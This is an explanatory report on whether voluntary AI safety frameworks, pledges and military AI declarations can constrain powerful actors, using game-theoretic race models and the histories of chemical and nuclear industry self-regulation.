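# Can voluntary AI governance constrain corporations, militaries and authoritarian states?

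## What are voluntary AI frameworks, and who holds power over AI?

Voluntary AI governance consists of limits that companies and states set for themselves, or promise to one another, without being legally required to. Most current limits on the most advanced AI systems are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, the text calls for each company to monitor its own models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee receive the reports. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally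 binding' safety commitments* that it came with no enforcement mechanism.

A company that later ignores the document will not break any law. Companies may still keep their word, out of conviction or because they fear what Congress would do if they didn't. It is unclear whether such promises can constrain the companies, militaries and authoritarian governments that have the most power over AI and the most to gain from keeping it.

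### From private policy to treaty

A voluntary framework is a set of limits or procedures that an actor adopts or signs without a legal duty to do so, and can leave without a legal penalty. A binding rule is a limit that a court, regulator or treaty body can apply to an actor against its will. A framework that a chief executive signs under heavy pressure is still voluntary if the company can later leave it without a legal penalty.

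The easiest way to place an instrument on the scale between the two is to ask who writes it, who checks compliance and who can punish a breach. A company's own policy is at the private end. The main example is the safety framework, a published document in which a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general-purpose models) says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes the document, checks its own conduct and can change the document at any time. Customers, employees and investors may punish a breach by leaving if they learn of it.

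Signatories to a pledge agree on a text with a government or with one another, and because the pledge is public, breaking it damages their reputation. Often, nobody checks whether they keep it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 on, and found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor them.

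The scale measures who can enforce a limit and indicates little about how strict the limit is. A voluntary pledge can demand almost as much as a statute could. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies pledged to set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets each company set its own thresholds, with input from its government "as appropriate", and change its approach later if it publishes the reasons.

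States make pledges too. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), which the United States announced that November, consists of measures that states "should" take. In AGORA's copy of the text, the endorsing states promise to implement these measures and to release "appropriate information" about doing so, but there is no clause on outside checking or penalties. A US military page from Joint Base San Antonio describes the contents as "non-legally binding guidelines".

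Conditional market access gives companies a stronger reason to keep their promises. A government, or a very large buyer, controls something the company wants, such as a contract, an export licence or an undisturbed product launch, and grants it to companies that accept certain conditions. The government writes the conditions, checks compliance with its own staff, and punishes violations by withholding the benefit. The United States moved in this direction in 2026. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, announced agreements that let it evaluate companies' models before public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June Trump signed an order giving the federal government access to the most advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier proposal,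 as WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* recounts. Both arrangements are voluntary on paper, but companies may find it hard to refuse a government that also issues export licences.

Under a statute, the legislature writes the rule, a regulator checks compliance, and a regulator or court punishes violations. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the pact signed in Washington with the European Union's rules, under which the same companies face fines of up to 3% of global turnover for violations.

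Treaties come last, though they are not always the tightest constraint on a powerful state. States write them, an inspectorate checks compliance if the treaty creates one, and punishment is mostly left to other states, which may not dare to impose it. States rarely even attempt treaties on military AI. In 2025 an international commission recommended a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) records that the states that met in Spain the following February, at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), left this recommendation out of their text. The document they did adopt, REAIM (2026), invites governments to share information about matters such as legal reviews "where consistent with national security", and leaves each government to judge what that allows.

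A voluntary text can also become more binding. The Biden administration's framework for AI in national security, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, ordered that military use of AI "shall adhere" to the Political Declaration. That turned a promise to other states into an instruction to American officials, although a later president could withdraw the instruction.

The table sets out the main voluntary instruments. The number of signatories depends on when they were counted. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 54 signatory states for the Political Declaration in March 2024. RSIS counted 40 for the latest REAIM text in February 2026, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45.

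| Instrument | Date | Signatories | Content | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023, last signatory July 2024 | 16 companies | Test models, protect them from theft, report publicly on risks | None |
| Company safety frameworks | From 2023 | At least 12 companies, each for itself | Dangers to test for and steps to take on finding them | None |
| Political Declaration on military AI | November 2023 | 54 states by March 2024 | Legal review, testing, senior oversight, means of switching systems off | None |
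| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at launch | Publish a safety framework; hold back models with intolerable risks | None |
| REAIM summit texts | 2023, 2024, 2026 | More than 50, more than 60, then 45 states | Principles for military AI, then invitations to put them into practice | None |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | None |

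### Verification and capture

A penalty would be of little use if nobody could tell when a signatory had broken its promise. Verification means that an outsider checks whether the signatory is keeping its promise, using access the signatory does not control. That access is the hardest condition to meet. The six signatories of the 2026 accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. If a company chooses and pays the auditor and decides which files to open, the audit may be honest and useful but still fall short of verification. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and stands to gain from demand for accredited ones.

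Even a checker with full access can be captured. Capture happens when an actor steers a public rule, a regulator or a technology towards its own interests, even though it was meant to constrain that actor or serve other people. A company can capture a regulator by supplying its experts and drafting its standards, and a government can capture a company so that its technology serves whoever is in office. Corporate capture of regulators is the concern behind Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*, which criticises a proposed federal working group that reportedly had seats for government and industry but none for independent researchers.

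### Where power over AI comes from

Power over AI is the ability to decide which models exist, who can use them and for what. It starts with hardware, since training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialised chips running together in data centres. A 2023 White House executive order, since rescinded, named semiconductors, computing power, cloud storage and data as assets that dominant firms could use against competitors. An intergovernmental declaration published by the Lithuanian government covers a longer supply chain, from minerals to frontier models.

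Companies hold most of the power over AI. Nvidia designs the chips on which most developers train, and a small group of companies owns or rents the data centres. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI were among the companies that signed a promise, sought by the Trump administration, that new data centres would not raise household electricity prices, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which are among the companies that rent out the most computing power, did not sign the September accord.

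The frontier companies also hold the model weights, the lists of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Stealing the weights therefore transfers a good deal of power at once, and so does publishing them, which a company cannot undo. The researchers who know how to train such models mostly work for companies, drawn by salaries that few governments can match. Their freedom to quit is one of the few checks on an employer's private policy. Companies also have investors' money and control the phones, search pages, office software and cloud services through which people reach a model.

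A military has less power over AI than its budget suggests. It has money, secret data, closed networks and the authority to decide which systems its forces use. But for the most capable general-purpose models, it mostly depends on companies, whose usage policies set the terms on which customers can use them. If it needs more leverage, a military can fall back on the power of the state.

Legal coercion is the one source of power that no company holds. Governments can deny a licence, demand documents, ban a sale or prosecute. The National (2026) reports that the Trump administration, despite its stated commitment to deregulation, took a regulatory approach to Anthropic after the company refused to remove protections on its technology. In a democracy, a company in that position can go to court, lobby the legislature or wait for the next election.

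Under an authoritarian government, one that neither free elections nor independent courts can check, those exits are closed or nearly so. Such a government can order a domestic company to hand over weights or data, and it can stop staff from leaving the country. It needs no order when it owns the developer, as the government of Abu Dhabi owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which signed the Seoul commitments. Its control over hardware is weaker. American export controls restrict the chips that Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer that also signed at Seoul, can buy, which gives the US government some leverage over a company under Chinese rule.

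### Signing, complying and being constrained

People arguing about voluntary frameworks often conflate three questions: whether an actor signed, whether it kept its promises, and whether it acted differently because of them.

A signature is weak evidence of commitment when the text requires little. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a summit declaration in New Delhi that contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, as Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the REAIM text that same month. That text is not binding either, so their refusal is perhaps more informative than their signatures in New Delhi, because it suggests that both governments saw some disadvantage in signing.

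Companies may not keep the voluntary commitments they make, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they have. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British government's testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Wang and colleagues gave companies an average score of 53% on the White House commitments, but they counted only what companies had published, so a company that complied without disclosing it scored the same as one that did nothing.

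The third question is the hardest because nobody can observe what a company would have done had it never signed. If a developer already does red-teaming, which means hiring people to attack its own models in search of flaws, and then promises to do it, the developer will comply perfectly without the promise having constrained it. Wang and colleagues found that the earliest signatories tended to score higher. The pledge may have had longer to influence them, or the companies that signed first may already have been doing most of what they pledged. The scores fit both explanations. Better evidence comes from cases in which a company kept a promise even though doing so hurt its business, for example by delaying a release or losing a contract.

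Sceptics expect such cases to be rare. In their view, organisations will break a promise that carries no penalty once they gain from doing so, and the incentive to break such promises is growing. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* itself predicts more competitive pressure among developers and nations as AI speeds up its own development. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who says that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers can reduce the risks.

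Optimists see a voluntary promise as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg said of the September accord that "this is a start", and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures also let companies try different ways of meeting a goal.

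## Why would a powerful actor accept limits on itself?

A promise is credible when breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. If no court can punish a breach, the deterrent has to come from elsewhere, such as a rival that would retaliate or a legislature that would pass a law. Game theorists, economists and political scientists have modelled these incentives, and their models specify fairly exactly when an actor gains by restraining itself. Several of the models concern polluters or states on the verge of war, so applying them to AI takes some judgement.

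### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Suppose two AI developers each decide once, without knowing what the other will do, whether to race ahead or hold back for safety. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because the added danger offsets most of the profit. If only one races, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0.

Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival also races. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises beforehand doesn't help, because a developer that believes its rival's promise can gain 2 by breaking its own.

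If racing alone instead brings only 2, perhaps because a system built in haste could ruin its maker too, each side does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Some writers on AI call it a trust dilemma.

| Developer | Rival | Developer's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Developer's payoff in the stag hunt |
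|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 5 | 2 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

In this stag hunt, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. That threshold rises quickly as being left behind gets worse. If the payoff for being left behind, in the bottom row, were −4 instead of 0, the developer would have to be 83% sure that its rival would hold back. Two developers that both want restraint can therefore end up racing because each fears being left behind.

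*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is a stag hunt because the race is so dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), on the race to artificial general intelligence, ranks the outcomes in the same order. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the answer depends on four quantities: the gap in capability between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence and the uncertainty about the technology. That conditional answer is easier to defend, since governments disagree about how dangerous the technology is. A government that thinks the danger is small may expect a higher payoff from racing than its rival does.

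Blaming any race on a stag hunt also faces an old objection. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon thought it "farfetched" that a small number of states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem, since they could just talk. If he is right, a continuing AI race suggests that at least one side either would rather win than have both sides hold back or can't tell whether the other side is holding back.

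### Repetition and the speed of detection

Developers decide whether to hold back or race each time they train and release a model, so each can punish the other for cheating. The harshest punishment is the grim trigger, under which a developer holds back until its rival races and then races forever.

Call the payoff for cheating on a restrained rival T (5 in the example), the payoff for mutual restraint R (3) and the payoff for a mutual race P (1). The discount factor, δ, measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. At 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. Restraint forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if

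δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 is well above that threshold if another round is certain. But an AI race may end, for instance because one developer gains a lead that nobody can close, so the discount factor has to be multiplied by the chance that the race continues. If that chance is 0.7, the product is 0.63 and restraint is still worth more than cheating (8.1 against 6.7). If it is 0.5, the product is 0.45 and cheating is worth more (5.8 against 5.5). These figures favor restraint because they assume that neither side gets anything once the race is over. If the cheater is likely to win a lasting prize, cheating is worth more than they show.

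Fearon describes an extreme case of this. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated interaction can't keep the peace between them, however long they expect to live, because the first one betrayed would be dead and unable to retaliate.

Slow detection also makes restraint harder to sustain. If a developer can cheat for k rounds before its rival notices, it collects T for k rounds instead of one, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. With δ = 0.63, restraint survives if the rival notices after one round but not after two, since 0.63² is about 0.40. If the race were certain to stay open, a developer with a discount factor of 0.9 would hold back with a detection delay of six rounds but not seven.

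*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a fuller model of this problem, built after several AI executives called for slower development that September. In the model, two firms choose how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below the firms' maximum. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits. The firms can either race or pace themselves, slowing down so that safety research keeps up.

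The outcome depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disasters would arrive in a race. Let α measure how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, β how strongly its rival's capability lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms won't pace themselves permanently. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not. Between these cutoffs, the firms may pace themselves or race. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

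In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer pacing. But a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had kept racing. The loss is small, but a profit-maximising firm won't accept it unless it expects its rival to slow down too.

Firms also use new models internally before they release them, and a rival can't respond to a model it doesn't know about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between development and release. Whatever the lag, pacing is unstable at a low hazard and stable at a high one. At intermediate hazards, it survives only if the lag stays under a cutoff, so verification matters most there. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors could make an unapproved training run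 extremely difficult to hide, which would shorten the lag considerably if governments let them in.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a bleaker result for firms that can stop but can't clearly see whether their rivals have. When the risk of disaster is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. Without good monitoring, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to quit.

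### What rivals know about one another

Given how much detection helps, it is odd that in one of the best-known models of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), more information can make disaster more likely. Each team has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If its safety level is 0.8, the project has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of disaster. Unlike pure profit-seekers, teams also have a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

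For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the paper's formulas give a 0% risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains too little from cutting corners to justify the danger, but a leader that can see a rival close behind knows that cutting corners will keep it in front.

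More rivals and more enmity generally increase the risk. With five teams and no information, it rises from 0 to 60%. For two fully informed teams, it falls from 42% to 23% if enmity falls to 0.5. More information doesn't always increase the risk, though. When enmity is 0.5 and µ is also 0.5, so that skill counts for little compared with risk-taking, the risk is 78% with private information and 67% with full information. It is still lowest with no information, at 50%.

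The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so nobody can use information to punish anyone, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond. The models also involve different information. Knowing how capable a rival is helps a team decide how many corners to cut, while knowing whether a rival has kept its promise helps it decide whether to keep its own. An inspector who reports only on compliance would, at least in principle, provide the useful information without revealing the dangerous information about capability.

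### The threat of a law

A state can threaten all the companies under its jurisdiction at once, even those without close rivals. The chance that it will impose a binding rule if a voluntary one fails is the background threat. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled it for polluters, and SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture notes, lays out a textbook version. A regulator offers a firm a voluntary deal. If the firm refuses, the legislature passes a law with probability p. The firm accepts if

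cost of the voluntary deal ≤ p × cost of the law.

Suppose a law on testing AI models would cost a company $100 million. If the company thinks there is a 60% chance of such a law, it will spend up to $60 million on voluntary testing to prevent it. If it thinks the chance is 10%, it will spend at most $10 million. The company's values and the danger of its models are the same in both cases.

Voluntary measures can still achieve more than those figures suggest, because a company that chooses its own methods often complies more cheaply. If each unit of safety costs half as much under the voluntary deal, a 60% chance of a law can lead the company to provide 120% of the safety the law would have required, and a 10% chance can lead it to provide 20%. But when a law is unlikely, the regulator also has little to fall back on and will settle for a weaker deal.

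When several firms are involved, each can hope that the others will do enough to prevent legislation. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that such free-riding makes an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that part of an industry still has reason to join when faced with an explicit threat of a tax. Partial participation may be enough for pollution, where the total matters, but it is less reassuring for AI if a single developer outside the agreement could cause a disaster.

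Companies can limit themselves without waiting for an offer, in order to forestall law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this. Firms first decide how much to clean up, and consumers then decide whether to spend money organising and lobbying for a stricter rule. The firms do just enough that consumers don't find lobbying worthwhile. They needn't do anything if organising is very hard for consumers, and they may not try if it is very easy, because cleaning up enough to prevent lobbying may cost too much.

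Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required the cuts. Releases were lower in states where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups, which fits the theory if membership is a fair measure of the threat of regulation. But the federal government had required firms to disclose their toxic releases from 1987, and Maxwell and colleagues point out that this probably made the threat of regulation more serious in most states, giving firms more reason to make voluntary cuts.

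Maxwell and colleagues think that, under certain conditions, both firms and consumers gain when firms forestall a law, since consumers who could have fought for the law but chose not to must have received enough to satisfy them. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, are less optimistic. In their model, the regulator has to work to get a law passed, and has less reason to do so if a firm has already regulated itself. A law becomes less likely, and if the regulator then tries to negotiate a voluntary agreement, it gets a worse one than if the firm had done nothing beforehand.

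*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* provides some experimental evidence that modest voluntary environmental programmes make voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A weak pledge that every company signs may therefore be very useful to an industry that wants to avoid stricter regulation.

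The background threat works differently for states. In a democracy, the legislature can pass laws that bind the military and withhold its money. An authoritarian government faces no such check at home, so p is close to zero, and only other states can put pressure on it, for example by restricting exports.

### Promises by those who will be stronger tomorrow

The repeated game above assumes that a betrayed rival can still punish in later rounds. Advanced AI could remove that ability within a few years, and Fearon's best-known argument explains why this prospect makes agreement so hard. The argument applies even when both sides know each other's motives perfectly well.

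In a simple example, two states divide something worth 1 in each round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. State A has a 30% chance of winning a war today, but a 70% chance from the next round on. War reduces each side's payoff by 2. If state B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5, and A can expect 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. Peace leaves the full 10 to share, so a permanent split of 6 for B and 4 for A would be better for both than war now.

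A can't credibly promise that split. From the second round on, A will be able to demand 90% of the prize, because B would then do no better by fighting. Even if A gives B everything in the first round, B ends up with a total of only 1.9. B therefore attacks now and takes the 5. In general, B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and c is B's cost of war. What B fears, Fearon stresses, is the peace it would have to accept once A had grown strong, and not necessarily an attack.

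Powell (2006) showed that this case shares one basic mechanism with the gunslingers' problem and with disputes over things that themselves confer bargaining power. Advanced AI could plausibly be one of those things. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning directly and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

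The same problem arises inside a country. The Coase theorem in economics holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their bargains will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) argues that politics doesn't work that way because no outsider can enforce a bargain with whoever controls the state. A ruler who keeps power can break a promise not to abuse it, and one who gives it up can't be sure of receiving the promised compensation. Policies that leave everyone worse off can therefore persist.

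An AI company that promises to share its profits or accept public oversight once it has built a superintelligent system is in the same position as state A, and so is a government that promises not to use such a system against its opponents. Today, courts, rivals and employees could make either of them regret breaking its promise. They might not be able to once the system exists, so being sincere might not make the promise any more credible.

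Giving up some power before the shift, while others can still insist on it, might help. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory test, found that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when doing so required redistributing political power. For AI, this suggests arrangements that are hard to reverse, such as outside control over part of the hardware. A slower shift would also help. If A's chance of winning rose only from 30% to 35%, B could get 5.05 by accepting a deal and would have no reason to attack. Slowing AI development would therefore make other promises about AI easier to believe, though a promise to slow down has its own credibility problem.

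### Other reasons to hold back

An actor that fears accidents will prefer to accept limits if others do too, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. This fear supports limits that protect the actor itself, such as testing for loss of control, securing model weights against theft, and keeping unreliable systems out of nuclear command. It gives a government no reason to limit uses that harm only other people, such as tracking dissidents with a system that works as intended.

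A company that can be held liable for some harms to others has reason to test its products, keep records and turn away the riskiest customers. But it can't pay more in damages than it owns, so liability deters it least from the largest disasters. Liability also does little to restrain states, which often have immunity in court.

Companies may also limit themselves to please the people they depend on. Fleckinger and Glachant review a branch of the literature in which firms go beyond the law to win over consumers, motivate workers and attract investors. Because AI researchers are scarce and can leave, companies have an incentive to accept limits that those researchers care about and can observe from inside, such as a ban on certain military uses. That incentive will weaken if AI systems take over more of the research. Companies that want a good public reputation have a reason to take visible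 measures, such as publishing reports, but much less reason to take precautions that outsiders can't see.

Some restraint pays for itself. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon reports the theory that pollution is a symptom of inefficient production, so that cutting it also cuts costs. The equivalent in AI is making a model follow instructions reliably. Customers already want this, so a company hardly needs to promise it.

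A company can also use limits against its competitors. The SRCC notes mention firms that take voluntary action to promote rules that will burden others. This motive gives a large company reason to support expensive requirements it already meets, and it is one of the few motives that could make a company want a binding rule. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of an AI slowdown have warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents. The resulting rule may still reduce risk, but the motive indicates who will benefit from it, which is a reason to examine the details.

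Some executives and officials believe that a limit is right and will accept a loss to keep it. Conviction can support limits that the profit motive would not, such as refusing lucrative work, but only while the people who hold it stay in charge and don't change their minds. Anthropic, which talks a great deal about safety, has changed its commitment to pause.

### What the models leave out

In all of these games, the players agree on what counts as cheating, but voluntary AI frameworks rarely define it that clearly. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, so a rival that wanted to punish a breach would first have to show that one had occurred. If companies retaliate over every ambiguous act, the grim trigger will start races by mistake, but waiting for proof gives cheaters time to get ahead.

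One experiment suggests that a rival's last move may influence a developer more than any estimate of the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their own risk of a setback. People were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so, or when they had fallen behind. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often they chose it, and neither did their general attitude to risk. However, the participants weren't running companies, and Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern only after the data had failed to support their original hypotheses.

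Companies and states also contain groups that want different things, such as a company's board, investors and staff. A leader who breaks a public promise may lose votes or support at home, which is known as an audience cost. Fearon notes that a model that treats the state as one actor with a secure leadership leaves out such costs.

In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the chance that a law passes depends on a lobbying contest between polluters and environmentalists. A company with enough money can spend some of it on lowering that chance instead of on safety, and the better it is at lobbying, the less it has to concede.

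The textbook model's most serious omission concerns the regulator, which it assumes wants only what is best for society. A government that regulates AI may also be buying it for its military and trying to stay ahead of another country, so it may not want the company to hold back at all. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Trump administration used a background threat against a limit that the company had set for itself.

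## What happened when other industries regulated themselves?

American chemical makers and nuclear utilities each promised to regulate themselves after a disaster turned the public against their whole industry. The chemical programme did not measurably reduce pollution and may have increased it, while the nuclear one probably worked. The differences between them suggest what a voluntary framework needs for companies to follow it when doing so costs them money.

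### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the chemical industry as a whole. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

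Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by saving office paper. Each company graded its own progress. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled none, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Seoul commitments on AI leave companies similar freedom.

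King and Lenox measured emissions using federal disclosures, which began in 1987, rather than the association's figures. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. Firms with high emissions for their line of business were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox found no sign that membership improved firms' performance, but they caution against concluding that it made performance worse, because the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for fixed differences between firms.

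After 1990, firms outside Responsible Care began cutting their toxicity-weighted emissions faster, while members continued at their old pace. One possible reason is that the programme shifted public attention to non-members. The industry as a whole cut these emissions by nearly half over the period, so without a comparison group Responsible Care would have looked very successful.

Firms chose whether to join, which weakens the comparison. If those that found pollution hardest to cut joined to get help, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for factors that affected a firm's decision to join but not the emissions of the plant they were studying, such as the situation of the firm's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives Dow Chemical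 as an example. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might make Dow keener to join, but it shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, based on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't spread to the firm's other plants. In an earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, the increase appeared only in some versions of the analysis, so the evidence that membership didn't reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence for how much it raised it.

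Membership did reduce accidents over the same years, by 0.66 a year per 100 plants by one estimation method and by 2.99 by another. Companies may have had more reason to prevent accidents because an explosion damages their own plant and injures their own staff, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

### Adding outside certification

King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", and the industry partly met that condition by introducing outside checks. In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain outside certification.

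Adding third-party certification to voluntary programmes made no detectable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found a statistically insignificant effect. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, null results on two different outcomes weaken the case that audits alone can rescue a weak programme.

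A company can have its environmental management system certified without reducing its emissions. In September 2026, six AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors, whose checks could have the same weakness. Auditors would learn more by testing whether a model's safeguards withstand attack than by confirming that the company has a procedure for testing them.

### Hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. The industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The standard account is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*. Its title describes how utility executives came to see themselves, believing that an accident at any plant could ruin them all.

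INPO sends teams to inspect the plants. Around 2011, it was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. It now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, INPO executive Jeff Place said in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). When the teams find a serious gap, they document it and its causes, then work with the plant until the plant closes it. Once a year, INPO privately shows the chief executives a ranking of the best and worst performers, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

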